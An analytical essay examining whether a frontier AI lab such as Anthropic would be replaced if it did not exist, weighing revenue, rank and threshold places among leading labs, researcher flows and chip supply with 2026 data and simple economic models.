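In 2026 the American government removed Anthropic as a supplier, much as Conlon and Mortimer removed snacks from vending machines. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. According to Open Magazine's *THE CLAUDE WAR* (2026), Anthropic was willing to let the military use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose.

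The dispute escalated at the end of February, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Within a day, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

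Anthropic sued, with mixed results. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, called the government's measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her ruling still let the Pentagon stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A month later, in a separate and narrower case, an appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's blacklisting from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), with one judge dissenting.

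The Pentagon still wanted a frontier model after it fell out with Anthropic, and it found a willing supplier almost at once, as the replacement argument predicts. In this instance at least, one lab's refusal did not keep such models out of classified military work.

It is harder to say how much OpenAI gained because Anthropic lost. OpenAI had held its own Pentagon contract, also worth up to $200 million, since June 2025. It might have sold its models for classified work even if the Pentagon had kept Claude, since nothing obliges the military to use only one. If so, Anthropic had been taking little or nothing from OpenAI there, and *d* for that work would be close to 0. If the Pentagon would otherwise have stayed with Claude alone, *d* would be close to 1. The two announcements came within a day of each other, but their order and timing are consistent with both accounts.

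One contract also can't represent a whole market. The contract's full $200 million is less than 2% of the $11.5 billion that Anthropic earned in the second quarter of 2026. The Pentagon is one customer with plenty of money and an urgent need for the product, and it could switch suppliers without affecting the prices others paid. If Anthropic closed, all its customers would be looking for another supplier in the same month, and some would find the alternatives too expensive or not good enough.

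The case also doesn't clearly support the claim that the successor would be less careful. OpenAI either accepted terms from the Pentagon that Anthropic had refused or, if Altman's description is right, obtained much the same limits by negotiating differently. Which of these happened depends on the wording of the agreement and how the Pentagon applies it, but the revenue would be the same in both cases.

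### From revenue to risk

Even if *d* in revenue is high, concluding anything about danger requires a bridge premise, a claim that connects replacement in one sense to replacement in another. Defenders of a safety-focused lab can say that the money it earns is money its rivals can't spend on more dangerous models. Critics can say that its sales persuade investors to put more money into the whole field, and both claims may be true.

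Rivals do not have to pay for research out of sales, which is a problem for the defenders. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to 凤凰网. It must therefore have spent about $21 billion, more than half of which did not come from customers. Google can draw on its other businesses, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that in June 2026 it was planning to raise $80 billion for AI.

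Still, lost sales on this scale must matter to a company that is losing money. If *d* were 0.6, Anthropic's rivals would have had about $10 billion more revenue in that quarter if Anthropic hadn't existed. If all of it had gone to OpenAI, OpenAI's revenue would have doubled. Much of this money would have paid for the chips that serve the new customers, but some would have been available for research, and investors are more willing to fund a company with twice the sales.

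Even if the rivals have less to spend on research, the field as a whole may have more, because the new lab has a research budget too. Let the lab earn *R* and spend a fraction *a* of it on making models more capable. Let its rivals spend a fraction *b* of each dollar they would otherwise have earned. The lab then changes the field's total spending on capability by

*aR* − *bdR* = *R*(*a* − *bd*)

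If *b* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.6, the total falls only if the lab spends less than 30% of its revenue on capability. If the lab spends the same share as its rivals (*a* = *b*), the total falls only if *d* is above 1, which requires something like a price war. So the argument that a lab deprives its rivals of revenue is strongest for a lab that takes their customers and spends a smaller share of the money on capability than they would have.

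Anthropic has some freedom to do that. Its *S-1* describes it as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as the interests of stockholders. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. This suggests that Anthropic's *a* is not unusually low.

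The critics' premise is about investors, who care more about expected future sales than this year's. Anthropic's revenue is evidence that people will pay a great deal for frontier models, and OpenAI can show it to its own investors. Menlo Ventures calculates that every dollar spent developing models in 2026 is bringing in $1.70 of revenue. A figure like that encourages investment in any company with a good model, and perhaps in labs that do not exist yet.

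In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares worth $81.3 billion, a record for a company going public (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The headline of Dina (2026), *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, treats the sale as a measure of investors' demand for AI shares in general. Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because they were already enthusiastic about AI, and OpenAI's sales alone might have created that enthusiasm. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before Anthropic's shares began trading.

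Investors' money is also limited, and whoever puts a billion dollars into Anthropic has a billion less for its rivals, so it matters how quickly each company spends. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. If a rival would have spent that money at once, Anthropic had delayed some spending on AI by holding it. The delay may be short, since by his account the company has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

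A lab could therefore have a *d* of 0.6 in revenue and a negative *d* in investment, if it takes customers from OpenAI but also leads OpenAI's investors to put in more money. Adding the two effects would require a good estimate of how much investment each dollar of Anthropic's sales brings to its rivals, which nobody has.

Both premises concern the money for future models, but customers can also do harm with models already on sale. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. When Anthropic bans such a customer, a rival lab may take the business, or the customer may download a free model and carry on as before. In the second case, *d* is 0 for revenue and 1 for misuse.

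## A place among the leading few developers

A lab's place among the leading few can be a rank place or a threshold place. A rank place is a position in an order, such as third-best lab, so it is always filled if there are enough labs. A lab holds a threshold place by reaching a level, such as being within six months of the best model. Any number of labs can hold threshold places at once, so their number can rise or fall when a lab appears or leaves. The replacement argument has to be about threshold places, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, however many other models are better.

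### Ranks and levels

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines AI models' scores on many tests into a single scale. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a lab seven points behind the leader is roughly six months behind.

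A model can fall a long way in rank without getting any worse. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of 147 when it came out in November 2025 and later ranked 55th of 240, with a score of 153, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. Industry news often uses ranks. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced that Google was "back as one of the top three labs". Another company must have dropped out of the top three, even though its models had not gotten worse.

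The table below shows each developer's best ECI score in mid-August 2026. The right-hand column leaves Anthropic out and changes nothing else.

| Rank | With Anthropic | Without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic, 162.5 | OpenAI, 161.7 |
| 2 | OpenAI, 161.7 | Moonshot, 157.3 |
| 3 | Moonshot, 157.3 | Google, 157.1 |
| 4 | Google, 157.1 | Alibaba, 156.4 |
| 5 | Alibaba, 156.4 | xAI, 156.2 |

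Every rank is still filled, so *d* is 1 for ranks. Third place hardly changes, but the second-best developer is now Moonshot, a Chinese company, with a score 4.4 points lower, or nearly four months' progress. The number of developers scoring at least 161 falls from two to one, so *d* is 0 for that level. This arithmetic doesn't account for the better or worse models other labs might have built if Anthropic had never existed.

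A threshold can also behave like a rank if it moves with the leader. Suppose "at the frontier" means within five points of the best model. In mid-August only Anthropic and OpenAI qualified, and Moonshot missed by less than a fifth of a point. Without Anthropic, the best score would have been OpenAI's 161.7, and both Moonshot and Google would have qualified. Removing a frontier lab would have raised the number of frontier labs from two to three, which makes *d* equal to 2, even though no model had improved. To avoid this, a comparison between two worlds has to use the same level in both.

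### How many labs are near the frontier

The next table uses Epoch AI's scores to show how many developers were near the frontier at different dates. A developer counts as near the frontier if its best model scored at least as high as the best model available three, six or twelve months earlier.

| Date | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
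| End of 2025 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Mid-August 2026 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

At the end of 2023, OpenAI was the only developer within six months of the frontier. The number of developers that close then rose to six, fell to three and rose again to five, which doesn't look like a fixed number of places. The number within three months was much steadier, at one or two.

Small errors could change these counts. Anthropic missed the three-month mark at the end of 2025 by 0.03 points, and xAI missed the six-month mark in August 2026 by 0.07. The margin of error on a typical score is two or three points. Epoch AI also refits the whole index whenever it adds new results. In one of its datasets from earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By September, Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead, though neither model had changed.

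Some evidence also suggests that developers of open models tune them harder for standard tests. If so, the counts make companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek look stronger than they are. But the same group of challengers can also do well on a different measure. In Artificial Analysis's ranking of models on work tasks, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max (1809) and Meta's Muse Wonder (1770) were above Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (1733), though the gap between Meta and Google was within the margin of error.

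The usual picture of three leading labs fits the autumn of 2026 fairly well. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, a gap of less than three months. In November the top two models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), and the best score had reached 173. That would leave Gemini 4 Argon six months behind, but Google itself is probably closer, because its newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, did well in a test of learning from practice that Ou describes in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*.

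### What could limit the number

The most obvious limit is the computing power needed for training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 after training with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth as many. xAI used perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ on Grok 4, far more than OpenAI used on GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored three points lower than GPT-5. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and none of the three includes failed experiments. Still, they suggest that a great deal of computing power doesn't guarantee a place among the leaders, and that matching last year's best models takes much less of it than matching this year's.

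Staying at the frontier is expensive because the frontier keeps moving, and it may move faster when there is more money to be made. The economist John Sutton used this idea in 1991 to explain how a market can grow enormously without supporting more companies.

Start with a market in which the cost of competing is fixed. Suppose buyers spend a total of *S* a year on AI models and *N* identical labs share the business. In a standard model of competition, each lab has *S*/*N*² left after the cost of serving its customers. If developing a model costs *F* a year, labs enter until *S*/*N*² equals *F*, which gives

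*N* = √(*S*/*F*)

If buyers spend $100 billion and development costs $4 billion, the market has room for five labs. If spending grows to $400 billion, it has room for ten.

Now let labs choose how good to make their models, and suppose that a 1% improvement in quality adds *γ*% to the cost of development. Each lab keeps improving its model until another improvement would cost more than it would earn, and new labs enter until profits disappear. The number of labs then satisfies

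(*N* − 1)²/*N* = *γ*/2

In this model, the number of labs the market can support doesn't depend on its size. When *γ* is about 2.7, there is room for three labs whether buyers spend $90 billion or $360 billion. In the smaller market each lab spends $10 billion on development, and in the larger one each spends $40 billion. More customers make a lead more valuable, so the labs spend the extra money trying to get ahead of each other.

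Frontier AI does look somewhat like this. OpenAI's spending has grown along with its market, and in the third quarter of 2026 it spent about twice its revenue. But nobody has a good estimate of *γ*, and a research discovery could change it suddenly. The formula also assumes that all buyers agree on which model is better, but a lab could survive by being unusually good at one kind of work. It also assumes that each lab has to cover its own costs, whereas Google and Meta can fund a lab for years from their advertising profits.

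Even a firm limit on the number of leading labs wouldn't guarantee a replacement when one leaves. If the market has room for five labs and only three exist, one departure leaves two. The number stays fixed only if the market is full, at least one capable developer is staying out only for that reason, and that developer can reach the departed lab's level soon enough to matter. A government that issued exactly three licences to frontier labs and kept a queue of qualified applicants would come close to meeting these conditions. No government does this, and the entry costs in Sutton's theory are a much weaker barrier than a licence, since a rich enough investor can always choose to enter at a loss.

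### Who has come and gone

In 2021 the leading developers of large language models were OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, which Google owned but ran separately. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, in 2023, so the list became one name shorter even though neither lab had shut down.

Newcomers could catch up quickly in those years. Anthropic took first place on the ECI in February 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, about three years after its founding. xAI started in 2023, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 was within a point of the best model. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 was three points behind OpenAI's o1, and in July 2026 Moonshot reached third place with Kimi K3.

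Other developers fell behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind the best model in July 2024, but its Llama 4 Maverick was more than eleven points behind in April 2025. By August 2026 Meta had narrowed the gap to about seven points. The French company Mistral went from 2.5 points behind in July 2024 to 19 in April 2026. The Chinese startup 01.AI was about level with Google at the end of 2023, but the index lists no model from it after early 2024.

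A few labs ended up inside larger companies without a formal takeover. In 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, Amazon hired the founders of Adept, and Google rehired the founders of Character.AI. Each move left one fewer independent developer trying to build leading models.

The top-ranked model changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes since February 2024, with a model typically staying first for about seven weeks. The leading company changes less often. Epoch AI's September data also show 17 changes of model, but in eight of them one OpenAI model replaced another. Many companies have entered the industry, but only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have held first place since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

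Google's bad spell in 2026 is the nearest thing to an experiment. In February it was less than two points behind the leader. By mid-August it was more than five points behind, and no other developer had moved up to join OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google's place at the top stayed empty for some months. When Google came back in the autumn, it didn't displace anyone. This is only mild evidence against a fixed number of places, because Google kept its researchers, chips and customers while it was behind, whereas a lab that closed would leave them for a successor to pick up.

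### The next labs in line

Several well-funded startups hope to reach the frontier. In *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimates when each of six of them will first have a frontier model. Each estimate is a range, from the date by which FutureSearch sees a 10% chance that the startup will have one to the date by which it sees a 90% chance.

| Lab | Started | Median date for a frontier model | Range | Computing power, end of 2028 (gigawatts) |
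|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | April 2031 | Nov 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | Oct 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 |
| Thinking Machines | Feb 2025 | Jan 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025 | Oct 2036 | Aug 2029 to never | 0.16 |
| Discovery Loop | Aug 2026 | Jan 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | June 2039 | Sept 2030 to never | 0.028 |

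FutureSearch's definition of a frontier model combines a ranking with a threshold. If a lab releases its models, one of them must be in the top five on a recognised index. If it doesn't, as with Safe Superintelligence, reporting and independent expert assessment must establish that its model is "frontier-class".

A place in the top five depends on rank, so it would be easier to get if Anthropic weren't there. In October 2026, the five leading models on Epoch AI's index came from three labs, and two of the five were Anthropic's. Without those two, the next two models would have moved into the top five, and a newcomer could have qualified with a lower score. Some of the apparent replacement would therefore result from defining the slot by rank.

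Even so, Anthropic needed about three years to reach the top, and xAI needed about two to come within a point of it. FutureSearch expects Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines to need nearly seven. If that is right, a place opening today would probably stay empty much longer than one that opened in 2021, so "another lab would have been founded instead of Anthropic" is more plausible than "another lab would replace Anthropic if it closed now."

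Money is one reason for the wait. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion, and FutureSearch expects that total to reach $12.5 billion by the end of 2028, the most of the six, while Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026. Thinking Machines has the best prospects for computing power, but its expected 0.9 gigawatts is about a tenth of what OpenAI is building towards. Its first foundation model, Inkling, came thirteenth of roughly a hundred on Artificial Analysis' index. Reflection AI rents computing power under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice, and its first model scored 30 when fifth place required 54.

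The chance that some newcomer will succeed is higher than the chance that any particular one will. The three fastest labs each have at least a 10% chance of producing a frontier model by July 2028. If those chances were independent, the chance that at least one of them does so would be at least 27%. The real figure could be lower, because a single event, such as a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic, might let all three catch up together.

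These forecasts are also for a world in which Anthropic exists. If it closed, a startup might hire its researchers and win over its investors, and the dates could be years earlier. But FutureSearch's author expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of the six has anything serious. On that view, a successor would arrive too late, so a vacancy now would matter a great deal.

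### Would the place have stayed empty?

Some defenders of Anthropic think that without it only OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be at the frontier, and that OpenAI might be pulling ahead by using AI to improve its own AI. They doubt that such a world would have as much cooperation with the UK's AI Security Institute, as many tests for dangerous behaviour, or as much money for safety research. They also doubt that any leading company would take Anthropic's level of precautions. People who make this case can still be unsure whether Anthropic has done good overall, but they object that critics compare Anthropic with nothing, when the realistic alternative is a frontier led by OpenAI.

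The defence that Anthropic is a competitor worth having is reasonable, but it isn't the replacement argument. If two labs would lead without Anthropic and three lead with it, *d* is 0 in threshold places, and Anthropic is one more competitor, as its critics say. Anyone who relies on this defence has to count any speed Anthropic has added to the race against Anthropic, and can't dismiss it by supposing that another lab would have added the same.

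The rival view is that another company would have filled the place, since customers wanted an alternative to OpenAI and large companies had the money to back one. Amazon is a good candidate. But its own model, Nova Pro, scored only 124 in December 2024, when the best score was 143, so money and motive were evidently not enough. Amazon may have tried less hard, though, because it already had a large stake in Anthropic.

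New developers such as xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot keep arriving, which supporters of this view can cite, but these companies arrived while Anthropic was there. If they would also have existed without it, they don't count as replacements. A replacement would have to be a company that Anthropic kept out or held back, for example by hiring the people who would have made it a leader, and nobody has identified one that would clearly have reached the top. If the place means being within three months of the best model, it probably would have stayed empty for a while, judging by entry and exit so far. If it means being within a year, Anthropic's absence would have left nine such developers in August 2026 instead of ten, which is a small change, though no other company would have replaced it.

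### Whether one lab encourages others

A lab that fills an otherwise empty place may also encourage investors to fund more labs. Critics of the idea of a "successful, careful AI lab" made this objection in 2023 and added that another leading company gives the leader a reason to hurry. One critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought forward the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and shortened the time to transformative AI by three to five months.

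The reply was that one company makes little difference in a crowded field where everyone is already under pressure. The critic answered that the field wasn't crowded, because almost nobody apart from OpenAI and Anthropic was offering models of that quality, and Google had barely been competing for months.

Epoch AI's index supports the critic about the rest of the field. Google's PaLM 2 scored 115 in May 2023, against 126 for GPT-4. But Anthropic wasn't very close either. Its Claude 2 scored just under 120 that July, when progress was only about six points a year, so Anthropic was about a year behind. If OpenAI was hurrying because of Anthropic, it must have been worried more about what Anthropic would do next than about what Anthropic was already selling.

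The two sides also disagreed about how much an early release speeds up transformative AI. Releasing a product three months sooner doesn't necessarily bring transformative AI three months closer, because research continues whether or not the public can use the results, and companies that were already rich could work at nearly full speed before the release. The critic thought three months was more likely a minimum, since an early release brings in money and talent that speed up the next stage, and the effect compounds. The defender saw no reason for the gain to grow, because the events that excite investors would almost certainly have happened anyway, and moving them all three months earlier moves the end point about three months earlier. An early release also alerts politicians sooner, which helps anyone hoping for regulation.

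The defender shared the critic's worry in mid-2022 and became less concerned after ChatGPT had already set off the rush of investment. That is a good reason to judge founding a lab in 2021 more harshly than keeping one open in 2026. By August 2026, ten developers were within a year of the frontier, and adding or removing one would hardly affect whether investors thought AI was worth backing. A single developer could matter more to the pressure on the leader. Only Anthropic and OpenAI were within three months of the frontier, and they were less than a point apart, or about three weeks of progress. If OpenAI hurries mainly because of companies that could overtake it in the next few months, Anthropic was nearly all of its competition that summer.

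## A share of the researchers and the chips

When a lab closes, its place near the frontier may stay empty, but its researchers will probably find other jobs, and somebody else will use its chips. So someone who drops the claim that another lab would appear can still argue that mostly the same people would be building similar models for other employers, on mostly the same chips. Whether that is right depends on where the researchers and chips would have gone and what other companies would have done with them.

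### Where the staff would otherwise work

This example assumes a lab with 1,000 researchers and counts only rival frontier labs as "others". The table gives *d* for four guesses about where those researchers would work if the lab didn't exist.

| At rival labs | In academic or nonprofit safety research | Outside AI | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
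| 600 | 150 | 250 | 0.6 |

The value of *d* is 0 whether the researchers would otherwise have studied AI safety at a university or designed video games, because either way the lab has brought 1,000 more people into frontier development. But recruiting from universities and nonprofits also leaves fewer safety researchers whose pay doesn't depend on an AI company.

The lab may still increase the total amount of safety research. In the mixed case, suppose 50 of the 150 safety researchers keep working on safety after they join, and the other 100 switch to making models more capable. If 200 of the 600 people from rival labs move to safety, the world has 100 more safety researchers than it would have had without the lab, though 150 fewer independent ones.

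A lab can hire researchers from a rival without leaving the rival with fewer. If Google has decided to employ 5,000 researchers and refills every post, it still has 5,000 after losing 600 to a new lab, and *d* is 0. If Google already hires every good researcher it can find, it stays 600 short, and *d* is 0.6. Replacements may be less experienced, so a *d* that measured experience rather than headcount could be well above 0 even when Google refills every post.

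Companies can also draw on a growing pool of people. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2026), which analyses career data, found that AI and machine-learning specialists' share of engineering jobs had grown by 39% since ChatGPT came out, and research engineers' share by 28%.

### Who has moved

Anthropic has hired heavily from its rivals. SignalFire's 2025 report found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse (Fortune, 2025). TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that SignalFire's researchers expected some imbalance because Anthropic was the fashionable startup and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. The ratios also don't show how many engineers moved, since eight moves against one give the same ratio as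 800 against 100.

More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25% of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's count excludes managers and may miss people without a public profile.

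Zeki also compared arrivals with departures. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind hired about 2 for each departure in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in the spring of 2023. Because all four hired about two or more people for every one they lost, at least half or so of their recruits must have come from elsewhere, even if every leaver had joined one of the other three. The figures cover slightly different periods, but they are good evidence that the labs are not dividing up a fixed stock of researchers. Anthropic could still have hired mostly from rivals, which then replaced those people from outside the group.

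DeepMind's losses look less serious once we count its hiring. Zeki reported a net loss of expertise in large language models and systems that handle images and sound, because 19.2% of leavers specialised in these areas and only 15.6% of joiners did. But if 200 people joined for every 100 who left, about 31 specialists joined for every 19 who left. DeepMind would have gained specialists overall, though perhaps not the best ones. In June 2026 it lost Noam Shazeer, who had helped to lead its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

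The origins of a lab's founders are also a poor guide to the rest of its staff. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering workforce has grown by about 152% a year. At that rate, if few people leave, about 60% of the staff at the end of any year joined during it. The founders came from OpenAI and might have stayed there, but someone who joined in 2026 had different options and may have started out at a university or a bank. None of these figures measures how many of the staff would otherwise have gone into independent safety research.

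Some people who leave a lab start their own. Former DeepMind researchers founded three of the six startups in FutureSearch's forecasts: Reflection AI, Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop. Others return to established companies. When several people left Thinking Machines in January 2026, at least one was heading to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). The same article notes that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot do not compete for the same pool of talent. This matters for identifying the successor because, without Anthropic, Moonshot would have had the second-best model in August 2026, but Anthropic's researchers would mostly have been working for American companies.

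### When one lab becomes two

Anthropic began when a group left OpenAI, and the general case is a good test of what replacement means. *Is there an analysis of the common consideration*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asks whether splitting an AI lab in two brings transformative AI sooner, and so makes a catastrophe more likely. (Transformative AI would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.)

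Suppose a lab with 200 researchers splits into two labs of 100. Everyone at the new lab would otherwise have worked at the old one, so *d* is 1 for talent. If both build frontier models, there are two frontier labs instead of one, so *d* is 0 for threshold places. A defender who says the split added no researchers to the field and a critic who says it added a competitor are both right.

The worry is that people who used to cooperate now compete, and so work faster, while safety researchers elsewhere do not. Each competing group may also neglect its own safety work to keep up with the other. But the LessWrong question suggests that labs also compete on safety, because they expect regulation and want to attract talented people. Anthropic's success in recruiting fits that suggestion, but financial reward could explain it more simply. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that one attraction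 of OpenAI and Anthropic was the chance to own shares before the companies went public.

A split could also slow progress by wasting effort. Both labs have to write similar software, and each may repeat experiments that have already failed at the other. The LessWrong question raises the extreme case, in which every researcher works alone.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which a lab's progress in software depends on its research labour *L* and the computing power *C* that it uses for research:

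pace of progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

The exponents add up to one, so a lab with half the researchers and half the chips progresses at half the pace. If the two new labs share everything they learn and never duplicate work, together they match the old lab's pace. If they share nothing and both discover the same things, the best models improve at half the old pace.

To match the old pace with half the researchers, each lab would need 2^(0.55/0.45), or about 2.3, times as many chips as the undivided lab had. The two labs together would need nearly five times as many. So a split with complete secrecy and complete duplication speeds up AI only if it attracts a great deal of extra money or makes people work much harder.

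The split between OpenAI and Anthropic may have attracted extra money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year over a similar period. An undivided OpenAI would also have bought more chips, and nobody knows whether it could have raised as much as the two companies did separately. But the labs never duplicate each other's work completely, and the more they learn from each other, the less extra money it takes for the split to speed up progress.

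Competition may also change what people work on. The LessWrong question supposes that it speeds up straightforward engineering, such as training larger models, but makes unexpected discoveries less likely. A split would then bring transformative AI closer if it needs only larger models, but could delay it if it needs another breakthrough. Former DeepMind researchers complained to Nolan about a similar change, saying the lab had moved from open-ended science to improving and selling Gemini. DeepMind was reacting to OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so this would probably have happened without the split.

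Rivalry can also make labs more secretive, which slows everyone else. In 2025 DeepMind reportedly began holding back some sensitive papers for six months so competitors could not benefit. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If a lab kept all such improvements to itself for six months, a rival would need about 2.4 times as much compute to match it. DeepMind's policy covers only some papers, and researchers who change jobs take much of what they know with them, so the real advantage must be smaller.

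The last consideration on LessWrong is that a competing lab was inevitable, so a split does good if the new lab is more careful than the one that would otherwise have appeared. This again raises the question of whether anyone else would have filled the new lab's place. Knowing that the researchers would have had jobs at OpenAI doesn't help answer it.

### Chips this year and in 2028

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In the third quarter of 2026, it was short of capacity on its most advanced production lines and in packaging, which joins processors to fast memory. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC was changing how it divided this capacity among its customers, and that Amazon's chip designer, Annapurna, got more. With supply this tight, *d* for a single year's chips is close to 1.

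To meet the demand, TSMC plans to double its packaging capacity from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). The shortage has sent some orders to other manufacturers, as Chen reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (2026). Suppose a lab's chips use 26,000 of those 260,000 wafers a month in 2028, and TSMC would have built capacity for only 250,000 if the lab had never existed. Other customers get 234,000 with the lab and would have had 250,000 without it, so they lose 16,000 of the 26,000 wafers the lab uses, and *d* is 16/26, or about 0.6. If the lab closed suddenly in 2028, the capacity for 10,000 wafers that TSMC added because of the lab would still be there, so other customers could have all 260,000 and *d* would be 1.

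### Did a few people make the difference?

Counting researchers treats them as interchangeable. Some critics of the labs think this is badly wrong, because much of the recent progress came from small teams whose approach was unpopular until it worked. For example, they doubt that someone else would have built GPT a month later if Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, had not pursued the idea.

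Some people make a similar claim about whole labs. They suspect that most other developers are following OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind or pursuing dead ends, and that AI might arrive five to ten years later if those three stopped. Their main example is o1, the model OpenAI used in September 2024 to show that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, could teach a model to reason through hard problems in writing. Many researchers had tried something similar, but other labs put large resources into it only after OpenAI had shown that it worked.

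Such claims are hard to judge because we can see who got there first but not who else was about to. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months after the first version of o1. That is evidence that a capable team can catch up quickly once it knows what to aim for, but it doesn't show how long DeepSeek would have taken without o1 as an example.

Anthropic may have taken longer than OpenAI to get the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that this kind of training caused both changes. If so, knowing about an important idea was not enough to get its full benefit quickly, even for a lab with excellent researchers. The data are sparse, though,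 and many people instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI that helps with its research.

Even if the three labs together are hard to replace, any one of them might be easy to replace. Suppose each would find the next important idea within six months, and nobody else would find it for five years. The idea would still arrive within six months if one lab stopped, but it would take five years if all three did. *d* would then be close to 1 for each lab and close to 0 for the three together. The critics' claim is therefore a much better argument for a joint halt than for closing Anthropic alone, though the critics value one lab stopping partly because it might help persuade the others to stop.

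### What other companies would do with them

Two employers can also set the same person to very different work. Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The paper on its second version lists 29 authors, 13 of whom have since left DeepMind. But staying there did not guarantee further work on proteins. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had moved most of the 29 to other projects within a year, including Gemini, genomics and nuclear fusion. So we can't tell what a researcher would have contributed just by knowing who would have employed them. The same applies to a safety researcher whose alternative employer might have had them improve a chatbot instead.

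Researchers and chips are also each worth less without the other. Suppose two equal labs, A and B, each progress at a pace of 1 in Greenblatt's equation and discover different things. If A closes, the result depends on what B takes over from A.

| What B takes over from A | B's new pace | *d* in research progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| All the researchers | 1.46 | 0.46 |
| All the chips | 1.37 | 0.37 |
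| Both | 2 | 1 |

If B hires everyone but can't get more chips, *d* is 1 for researchers and less than half for what they achieve. The exponents are rough guesses, but the same would be true of any model in which researchers need chips to test their ideas.

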